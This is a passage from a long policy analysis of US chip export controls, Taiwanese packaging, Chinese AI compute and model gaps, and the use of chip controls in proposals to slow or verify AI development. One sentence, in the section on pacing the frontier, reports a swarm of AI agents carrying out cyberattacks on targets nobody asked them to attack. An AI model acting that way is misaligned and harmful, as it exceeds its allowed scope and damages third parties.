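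The American replacements are a few years away. Amkor expects to start production in Arizona in early 2028, and SK hynix expects to package HBM in Indiana in the second half of that year. TSMC expects to open its own Arizona packaging plant before 2029. Customers are helping to pay. Nvidia agreed in July to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance (Stanciuc, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, 2026). TSMC has signed a ten-year contract with Amkor (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026).

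In September Amkor raised its planned investment to $12 billion for a second phase. Construction of that phase should begin in late 2027, but the 35% tax credit excludes projects that begin construction after December 31, 2026. The second phase may therefore not qualify unless it counts as part of the first phase or Congress extends the deadline.

If these dates hold, AI chips will first be made, packaged and fitted with American-packaged memory entirely within the United States around 2028 or 2029. The memory dies inside the HBM stacks will probably still come from Asia.

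### The stake in Intel

Intel, the only American company that makes leading-edge logic chips, lost $18.8 billion in 2024. In July 2025 it warned that it might abandon its next manufacturing process unless a large outside customer ordered chips. In August the US government took 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, using subsidies that Congress had already funded but Intel had not yet received. The government also got the right to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority control of its foundry business.

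The deal gave Intel cash sooner and made the company less likely to sell its plants. It also released Intel from most of its construction milestones, so the government could no longer withhold money if a project ran late. Intel's big new site in Ohio, once due to open in 2025, is unlikely to produce chips before about 2030.

Intel makes advanced chips in volume. Its Arizona plant runs the 18A process, which roughly rivals TSMC's 2-nanometre generation, and can start more than 10,000 wafers a week, or about 43,000 a month. The plant mainly makes Intel's own processors, and the company did not expect yields to reach industry standards until early 2027. Intel's packaging plant in New Mexico may matter sooner to AI companies, because Google has reportedly booked it to package more than three million AI chips in 2028. To replace TSMC in an emergency, however, Intel would need customers who had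 already designed chips for its process, and the government's stake in the company does not provide them.

### Tariffs and the 2026 deal with Taiwan

The Trump administration preferred tariffs to subsidies. In April 2025 it opened an investigation of chip imports under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. Trump said in August that he would impose a tariff of about 100% but exempt companies that built plants in the United States. The tariff he imposed in January 2026 was far narrower and fell mainly on the H200s bound for China.

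The threat of a broader tariff still gave Washington bargaining power. On January 15, 2026, the United States and Taiwan signed a deal that capped the general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%, down from 20% (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would provide credit guarantees for another $250 billion. A Taiwanese company building chip plants in the United States could import up to 2.5 times the plants' planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction, and up to 1.5 times once the plants were finished.

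Take a plant designed for 10,000 wafers a month:

| | Duty-free imports | Made in the US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| During construction | 25,000 | 0 | 25,000 |
| After completion | 15,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |

American production replaces imports one for one. A company that uses its whole allowance makes 40% of the chips it supplies to the American market in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called impossible.

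The incentive depends on a sufficiently high tariff, and the deal did not set one. When it was signed, Cheng said that the final rates and quotas were still undecided and that the $250 billion had no deadline, Focus Taiwan reported. A tariff on chips alone would also not cover the many chips that enter the United States inside servers and phones.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes TSMC's extra spending to the deal. TSMC told investors it was responding to demand from American customers. Demand explains why the company is building so much, since it is expanding even faster in Taiwan, but the tariff threat better explains why so many of the plants are going to Arizona.

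### Taiwan's limits on exporting its newest process

Taiwan's government must approve TSMC's large investments abroad. It also lists processes of 14 nanometres and below among Taiwan's key technologies, and people who illegally pass them to foreign powers can be imprisoned. Officials long required TSMC's overseas plants to stay at least one generation behind its plants at home. In 2025 legislators strengthened the government's power to block investments abroad on security grounds, and officials then described a stricter "N-2" rule, under which overseas plants must be two generations behind.

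The rule has barely constrained TSMC so far because the company's own plans produce a similar delay. TSMC starts new processes near its research centre in Hsinchu, where the engineers who developed them can fix problems. Arizona will start making N3 almost five years after Taiwan did, and nearly two years after Taiwan started making N2. A conflict is more likely over A14, which AMD says it plans to use in Arizona. If American customers wanted it there soon after 2028, Taiwan would have to choose between enforcing its rule and satisfying the United States, its most important protector. The outcome would also depend on how officials count generations, because TSMC sells several variants of each process.

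### The silicon shield

Taiwan's leaders want to keep the best plants at home for security as well as jobs. The journalist Craig Addison argued in a 2001 book, *Silicon Shield*, that Taiwan's importance to the electronics industry protected it from attack. President Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase in 2021. In one version of the argument, China holds back because it needs Taiwan's chips. In the other, it holds back because it knows the United States needs them and would defend the island.

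China still needs Taiwanese chips, though less than it once did. Companies such as Xiaomi design phone chips for TSMC to make, and Chinese factories build Taiwanese chips into goods for export. But Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, and Chinese AI chip designers largely lost it in 2024.

The first version works only if Beijing also expects to lose the plants in a war, and it has good reason to. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the plants inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely. *Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants itself. The proposal implies that the ordinary shield may not be enough. It would also require Taiwan to promise to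 wreck its own economy when it most needed allies.

The premise that economic loss would decide whether Beijing attacks Taiwan is harder to defend. Beijing treats Taiwan as a question of sovereignty, and governments have accepted heavy losses over such questions before. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 although Europe was the main market for its gas. Beijing would also risk less with a blockade, which it could loosen at any time, than with an invasion. Taiwan's chip industry therefore probably deters an invasion better than it deters milder pressure.

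The American version has a similar weakness. Fighting for Taiwan might not save the plants, because the war could destroy them, so dependence gives Washington a strong reason to prevent a war but a weaker one to join it. The United States was committed to Taiwan long before TSMC existed, and it sent aircraft carriers to the area during the crisis of 1995–96, when the company was still small. Chips have added to an older American interest in keeping China from controlling the western Pacific.

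If chips do matter to American resolve to defend Taiwan, moving production could weaken it. Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican presidential candidate, said in 2023 that the United States should defend Taiwan until it had its own supply of chips, which he expected by 2028. Lutnick argued in 2025 that the United States could defend Taiwan better if it made half of its own chips, because its forces could not depend on a supply that the war would cut off. Both could be right, since moving production could make the United States more able to defend Taiwan but less willing. Production in Arizona has not yet changed either very much, because packaging is tied to Taiwan until about 2028 and most of the newest chips are planned for the island after that.

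### Does cutting China off make an attack cheaper?

Export controls may weaken the Chinese half of the shield. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that China has less to lose from the destruction of TSMC if it cannot buy TSMC's best chips. It might even gain relative to the United States, as some invented numbers show. Suppose American companies get 100 units of new AI computing power a year, 90 of them from Taiwan, and China makes five units itself:

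| | US supply | Chinese supply | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, before an attack | 100 | 10, with 5 from Taiwan | 10 to 1 |
| Free sales, before an attack | 100 | 50, with 45 from Taiwan | 2 to 1 |
| Either case, after an attack | 10 | 5 | 2 to 1 |

An attack on Taiwan would remove most of the American lead in new chips if export controls were in place, but would leave the lead unchanged if chips were sold freely to China. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power for some years.

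Supporters of the controls reply that the cost of a war to China goes far beyond AI chips. Bloomberg Economics put it at nearly 17% of Chinese output in the first year, against about 7% for the United States. Supporters also argue that China's own chip production would suffer, because SMIC and CXMT still rely on foreign machines, parts and materials that sanctions would cut off. China might therefore lose the five units in the table. Finally, they argue that chips sold freely to China would strengthen the armed forces that would carry out the attack.

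The first two replies are persuasive as long as Beijing sees AI as one industry among many. They would be less persuasive to leaders who believed that the country with the most computing power would soon gain a decisive military advantage, because even a very costly war might look better to them than falling further behind. Such leaders would also have reason to act before the American packaging plants open. There is no public evidence that Beijing thinks this way, and its decision to keep most licensed H200s out of the mainland suggests it does not consider itself desperate for chips.

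## What the controls have done to Chinese computing power and AI models

Chinese companies have far less AI computing power than American ones, a gap that supporters of the controls cite in their favor. Critics point out that the best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones.

The controls most directly limit the number and speed of chips in China. They limit the computing power Chinese companies can use less, because companies can rent chips abroad. They affect AI models least directly, because a model also depends on engineers, data and what its developer can learn from rivals. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI more than semiconductors. If so, an assessment of the controls has to cover their effect on AI as well as the number of chips.

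### Estimates of national computing power

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines this as a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100, so an H20 counts as about 0.15. The unit leaves out memory, so it understates how useful the H20 is for answering users' queries. It probably overstates how useful Huawei's chips are, because it also leaves out software.

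Epoch AI has published three sets of estimates:

| Method | Period | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records and Chinese production | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Sales and ownership | End of 2025 | Over 70%, for five companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Known computing clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

The newest figures are the customs data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so trade records show where most of them go next. The US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet yam News.

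The 5% figure in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) excludes smuggled chips. The cluster estimate is the weakest of the three because its data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A few well-documented Chinese sites could therefore raise China's estimated share a good deal.

Adding the smuggled chips brings the ownership estimate close to the customs one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025, out of roughly 22 million in the world. Its median estimate for smuggling is 660,000:

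(1.2 million + 0.66 million) / 22 million ≈ 8.5%

The 90% range for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which puts China's share between about 7% and 13%. The range for China's share should be wider, because the estimate of legal chips is also uncertain.

Rented chips are a much bigger unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published in May 2026, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure would add about a third to the computing power China had at home. The high figure would be about 40% of the world's total at the end of 2025, which is hard to believe because American companies were short of chips themselves. Even at the low figure, a count of chips inside China leaves out a good part of what Chinese developers used before the November 2026 rule.

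Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares all the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use anywhere. It projects how many times larger the American total will be:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, with rentals through big American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
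| Strict, with no H200 licences and firm action on smuggling and rentals | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Policy makes a large difference in 2027. By 2030, the success of Chinese chipmakers matters at least as much as policy. A strict policy with fast Chinese growth gives the same ratio as a loose policy with slow growth.

### How much of the gap comes from the controls

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, yam News reports, partly because it relies on slower models. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere:

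(10 / 18) / (90 / 82) ≈ 0.51

If China's chips had been of ordinary quality, the same number would have given it about 18% of the computing power. The controls are the obvious reason it has less, since Chinese companies bought Nvidia's best chips when they could. Beijing's limits on H20s and H200s account for some of the shortfall since mid-2025.

China has 18% of the chips instead of, say, 35% because American companies have spent more, not because of the controls. In early 2025, Alibaba planned to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, while five American companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 alone. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so they have less to spend on chips.

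The controls also affect spending, however. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because of the supply of AI chips. The controls have almost certainly reduced China's computing power, perhaps by half, but the United States would have had a large lead even without them.

### From computing power to better models

The case for the controls also requires that having less computing power slows Chinese research or limits the use of Chinese models, and that Chinese engineers cannot make up the difference with more efficient methods.

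Most of the computing power in AI research goes into experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of it went into the final training runs of released models. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips can still train one good model, but it can test far fewer ideas first and has to take chips away from research whenever its customers need them.

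In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that this handicap will grow as AI systems do more of the research, because a country with nine times the computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips. The 1.86 million H100-equivalents above are nearly three times what the American developer xAI had at the end of 2025, so a single national project could be formidable. But the chips are spread over many companies and sites, and pooling them would require those companies to stop serving their customers.

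The critics' best argument against the controls is efficiency. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, and a company short of chips has more reason to look for them. Supporters reply that both countries benefit from more efficient methods. If the United States has seven times as much computing power as China and everyone's methods become three times as efficient, the United States still has a seven-to-one advantage.

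*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that better methods let more developers reach any given level of ability, but also let the developers with the most chips go further. If a capability takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today and methods improve threefold each year, it will take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years. Controls can therefore delay a particular capability, but not for long, while the developers with the most chips may stay ahead throughout.

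A simple formula turns a ratio of computing power into a delay:

delay in years = ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth)

Here growth includes both larger training runs and better methods. If developers use four times as much computation each year and methods become three times as efficient, the yearly growth is 4 × 3 = 12. A sevenfold ratio is then worth:

ln 7 / ln 12 ≈ 0.78 years, or about nine months

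Doubling the ratio to 14 adds only about three months. This calculation assumes that both sides use the same share of their computing power on their best model and that neither copies the other. Neither assumption is quite true, but the calculation still shows how a sevenfold lead in chips can produce a lead of only a few months in models when the technology moves this fast.

The objection that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive is partly right, but Chinese developers publish much of what they find. American laboratories, which publish less, can use the same methods on more chips. Methods that only help with slow connections or small memories are less useful to American laboratories, so some of the Chinese gain stays in China.

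### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou financed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's slower-linked version of the H100 for China. The V3 paper breaks down the chip time:

| Stage | H800 hours |
|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 |
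| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 |
| Later training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. Some people suspected that the number was too low to be true, but the arithmetic supports it. By the usual rule of thumb, the main training took:

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Spread over 2,664,000 chip-hours, that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, or 17% of the H800's peak 8-bit speed, which is an ordinary rate. Meta had used about 30.8 million H100 hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token.

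The $5.576 million is the cost of one successful training run. DeepSeek's paper explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments from the figure, which also omits salaries, data and chip purchases. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The $5.576 million is therefore not comparable to an American company's whole budget, although many people compared the two.

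DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Critics of the controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

Supporters of the controls drew the opposite conclusion from V3. DeepSeek had trained it on chips that were legal only because of the flaw in the 2022 formula, so it provided little evidence about the tighter 2023 limits. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was roughly what one would expect from the normal improvement in methods. Amodei runs a competitor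 and favours the controls, but his comparison with older models is fair.

DeepSeek trained V3, a model near the frontier, on a few thousand second-best chips. This refutes the idea that limits on chip exports would soon leave Chinese developers far behind. It does not show that chips had stopped mattering, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with 50,000 H100s.

DeepSeek's later work fits the supporters' account better. Training R1 cost only $294,000 on 512 H800s, according to a paper in *Nature*, but it started from V3. DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed. In February 2026 Reuters quoted a US official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips, which nobody could legally send to China. DeepSeek released V4 that April with support for running it on Ascend chips. The company warned that a shortage of high-end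 computing limited how many people it could serve, and said prices would fall once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived.

DeepSeek was typical in relying on foreign hardware for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western chips. This may be changing. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim alongside leaked remarks by Liang about Huawei's systems. If the claim is true and the cost was reasonable, developers no longer need American chips to train large models.

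### The gap between the best models

By late 2026 there were two kinds of estimate, and they sound further apart than they are:

| Source | Date | How far behind the best Chinese models were |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on DeepSeek V4 | May 2026 | About eight months |
| Mozilla, on open-weight models | 2026 | Four months |
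| Dan Wang | November 2026 | Six to nine months |

Bloomberg Intelligence's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) compares test scores and reports that the gap fell to 6% from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. It also reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.AI, had reached the top of a ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through programming tasks on its own. China Daily, a state newspaper, gives a figure of 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

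The percentage gap between two models' scores depends heavily on the test. On an easy test, scores bunch together near the top even when the better model could do much harder work. If the best score rises by 0.75% a month, a 6% gap is equivalent to an eight-month delay.

Delays are easier to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of four months, which applies to models whose parameters anyone can download. Wang's estimate of six to nine months, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, is a judgement about whole laboratories. Wang also puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly seven to one, which would be worth about nine months by the simple formula.

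Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimates for 2026 fall within the same range. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but most measures suggest they did not. The gap has not clearly widened either, even though the controls have become tighter and the American share of computing power has grown.

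### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation helps explain why the gap has stayed small. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Those answers are good because of the computing power already spent on the stronger model, so distillation lets a developer short of chips benefit from a rival's chips.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. That is too little to replace the main training, but it could have replaced part of the later stages, where a few good examples of reasoning or coding help a great deal.

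The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The public evidence supports the weaker claim that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale. It does not show how much worse their own models would have been without distillation, and companies that publish innovations like DeepSeek's clearly have talent of their own.

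A better test began in the second half of 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic blocked distillation more effectively. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of those blocks. A person familiar with the matter said that the new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests the gap could reach nine months.

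Large models also often take longer than planned for ordinary reasons. In the same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters but which the company says performs like models three or four times its size. If outside tests confirm this, the company will have lost less than the delay suggests.

### Did the controls slow the leading laboratories?

The controls have probably set Chinese AI models back by months. The best evidence is what developers at different Chinese companies have said about their own work over several years. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January that a Chinese company had a less than 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. He said that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's computing power, while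 OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

Executives may blame chip shortages for problems they caused themselves. But Chinese companies also have reasons to understate shortages, because the Chinese government wants to hear that domestic chips are good enough and investors want to hear that the next model is on time.

The gap also has other explanations. American laboratories started earlier, earn more and can hire researchers from all over the world, including China. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese developers are pursuing other goals, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because Beijing's policy encourages those goals. A company that wants cheap models for factories and phones may not be trying to build the most capable model.

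None of these explains why companies that do want the best model keep complaining about chips. But because of them, we can't attribute the whole seven months to the controls. If the controls had halved China's computing power and nothing else had changed, they would account for ln 2 / ln 12 of a year under the simple formula, or about three months. That is a rough guess, but it's more realistic than zero or several years.

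### Wide use of AI

Using AI widely takes a lot of chips, so a shortage ought to show up there as well. Yet China's National Data Administration reported that daily use had risen from 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to more than 30 trillion by the middle of 2025. If a model of V3's size had produced every token, the work would have taken:

3 × 10¹³ × 2 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations a day

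The controls did not keep hundreds of millions of Chinese users from using chatbots. About 130,000 H100s would have been enough to serve them, a small part of what China had. This estimate assumes that each chip runs at a tenth of its peak speed, to allow for time spent waiting for data from memory, and so does about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

AI agents use many more tokens for each task, and by 2026 the shortage was more obvious. DeepSeek's warning about V4 was one sign, and another was that Beijing reserved much of its Nvidia supply for training and pushed companies towards Chinese chips for everything else. Even China's showpiece sites are small by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Horinger site cost $6.4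 billion, or about $79,000 for each H100-equivalent.

The controls therefore seem to have limited heavy commercial use more than everyday use. The low revenue of Chinese AI firms is consistent with this, but fierce price competition and customers used to free software would also explain it.

The controls have much less effect outside China. Any company can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on its own chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help these models spread. The House committee found that the models are already widely used across the American economy. Alibaba or Z.AI may earn little from this use, but it requires none of their computing power. Restricting China's access to chips is therefore a poor way to limit the influence of Chinese AI abroad.

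### Chips for the Chinese military

BIS justified the 2022 controls mainly by citing military uses of the chips, but the controls have had the least demonstrated effect on those uses. CSET researchers searched Chinese military purchase records from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all of them designed by American companies. After the controls, Reuters found tenders in which military bodies and military-linked universities bought restricted Nvidia chips, usually a handful at a time. For instance, a military unit in Wuxi sought three A100s in late 2023 and an H100 the following January.

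Some of those chips may have entered China before the ban. The public record is also thin because sensitive purchases are secret, and a tender doesn't prove that a unit received what it asked for. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* uses more recent procurement documents to argue for tighter restrictions. Such documents are good evidence that the Chinese military wants AI systems, but much weaker evidence of how the controls have affected what it has.

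An army can do a great deal with very few chips, which is a bigger difficulty for the controls. DeepSeek's V3 model takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. It fits on a single server with eight H20s, which has 768 gigabytes of memory and which Nvidia could legally sell to China until April 2025. Smugglers need to bring in only one server to supply a small unit, and no licensing system will stop every server.

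The military can also use models that civilian companies have trained. The House committee devotes part of its report to Z.AI, also called Zhipu, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, but that does not stop anyone in China from using its models. The best military justification for countrywide controls is therefore that if the controls set back the best Chinese civilian model by a few months, they also set back the military's model.

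The controls may have raised the cost of large military projects, such as simulating weapons or running AI across a whole command, and forced them to use slower Chinese chips. There is little public evidence either way, and China's weapons laboratories would get scarce chips first.

### What the controls cost American suppliers

The most careful study of the economic cost is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report that covers earlier controls on named companies. It compares American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar companies that had no such customers, before and after each announcement.

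The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what would be expected from overall market movements, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and $130 billion in total. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment also fell. Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that the controls had not targeted, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced them with customers at home or in friendly countries.

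The comparison accounts for anything that affected all American suppliers at once, such as a general fall in share prices. It accounts less well for the trade war, which may have hurt companies with sensitive Chinese customers in other ways. Share prices also reflect investors' fears, so part of the $130 billion may represent losses that never happened.

Forecasts of much larger losses appear too high for AI chips. Boston Consulting Group predicted in 2020 that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies 37% of their revenue. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that it would cost them $77 billion in the first year and cut their research spending by about a quarter. Neither forecast has been fully tested, because there has been no complete break. But Nvidia lost nearly all its Chinese sales of AI chips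 in 2025 and still grew rapidly. The forecasts may be more accurate for companies that sell chipmaking machines or ordinary chips, whose Chinese customers are harder to replace.

Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in chip supplies, based on tables of what each industry buys from the others. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts expected the November rule to reduce China's access to chips in the short term but increase its incentive to make its own.

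## Chip controls in proposals to slow or supervise AI

The United States has used its leverage over the chip supply mainly to keep advanced AI from China. Some AI developers and researchers want to use the same leverage against dangers that would exist even without the rivalry. Companies may build AI systems they can't control, and terrorists may misuse AI. If chip controls preserve a lead over China, American developers could have time to work more carefully. Governments could also track chips to keep them from terrorists, or count them to check that other countries are obeying an agreement to slow AI development.

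### Spending a lead on caution

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of using a lead this way, but his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls was mostly about winning the competition. Amodei expected that building AI better than nearly all humans at nearly everything would take millions of chips. If China could get millions, both countries would have such AI, and China might devote more of it to military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI could help build better AI.

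By September 2026, Amodei wanted American companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

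But Amodei argues, in passages quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), that any slowdown by American companies must be "limited by the lead" they have over Chinese developers. If they slowed down more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies had avoided, and perhaps give Beijing military dominance. Export controls matter to this plan because they lengthen the lead and so allow a longer slowdown.

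A simple calculation shows how much time a lead can buy. Express each country's speed as a share of its normal pace:

months until the lead is gone = lead / (Chinese speed − American speed)

delay gained = those months × (1 − American speed)

With the seven-month lead that Epoch AI found on average since 2023, the results are:

| American speed | Chinese speed | Lead lasts | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
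| Stopped | 100% | 7 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 100% | 14 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 75% | 28 months | 14 months |
| 50% | 50% | Indefinitely | No fixed limit |

If China keeps its normal pace, the delay cannot exceed the lead, however gently American companies slow down. The third row assumes that half of China's progress depends on American models, for example through distillation, so China slows down too. *America First*, a Substack essay, raises this possibility as speculation and suggests measuring how much foreign models depend on American ones. The scenario in the last row requires an agreement.

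Tighter controls would add little to these figures. Halving China's computing power would add about three months by the rough formula in the previous section, while Amodei wants a year or two.

Competition among American companies is a more immediate limit. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve its security and alignment. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and American companies are a few months apart. Six weeks is 12–23% of the lead over China but nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Export controls don't restrain American rivals, so Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits. This would need government help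 because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult.

The six-week delay may also add too little safety to justify the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group expects that requiring companies to wait 60–90 days before using a new model for AI research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5–5 months. If only American companies waited, the delay in automating white-collar work would use up at least half of a seven-month lead.

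Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal with China. He would fall back on slowing China and using up the US lead only if China insisted on racing.

Nobody knows how long alignment will take. If it takes one more year, a lead extended by export controls could provide much of that time, but if it takes ten, the controls can help only by bringing about a deal.

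### Keeping chips from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) draw on nuclear policy. They expect great powers to deter one another, because a country that came close to dominating the world through AI would risk rivals sabotaging its project. Terrorists are harder to deter, so the strategy is to deny them the means. Governments would treat advanced chips somewhat like fissile material, monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and using location checks to identify missing chips.

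Chip controls in these proposals serve a different purpose from the current controls, which treat China as the main danger. The United States and China both have reason to keep powerful AI from terrorists, so they could in principle track chips together.

The comparison with fissile material works well for production, because few plants can make either advanced chips or weapons-grade uranium, and both kinds of plant need specialised equipment. It works less well after production because customers can rent chips and use them over the internet, which is impossible with uranium. A thief can also copy a finished model, and a single server may be enough to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want AI companies to protect their models' parameters from theft and build in safeguards against misuse.

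Better training methods weaken the barrier too. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 20,000 chips about ten weeks. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after three years:

20,000 / 3³ ≈ 740 chips

That is about as many as the November 2026 rule lets one data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Tracking chips could therefore keep a given capability from a small group for a few years, and governments would have to prepare defences in that time. Tracking does little against models that developers have already published.

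### Counting chips to verify an agreement

An agreement to slow AI would be fragile if either country could secretly break it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer for general readers, starts from the lack of a workable way for one country to slow down alone, then surveys methods the two countries could use to check on each other. Chips are a natural thing to check because they are physical objects, large AI projects need many of them, and few companies make them.

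A system based on chips might work like this:

1. **Register the chips.** The company that packages each AI chip reports its serial number and buyer, and later owners report any sale.
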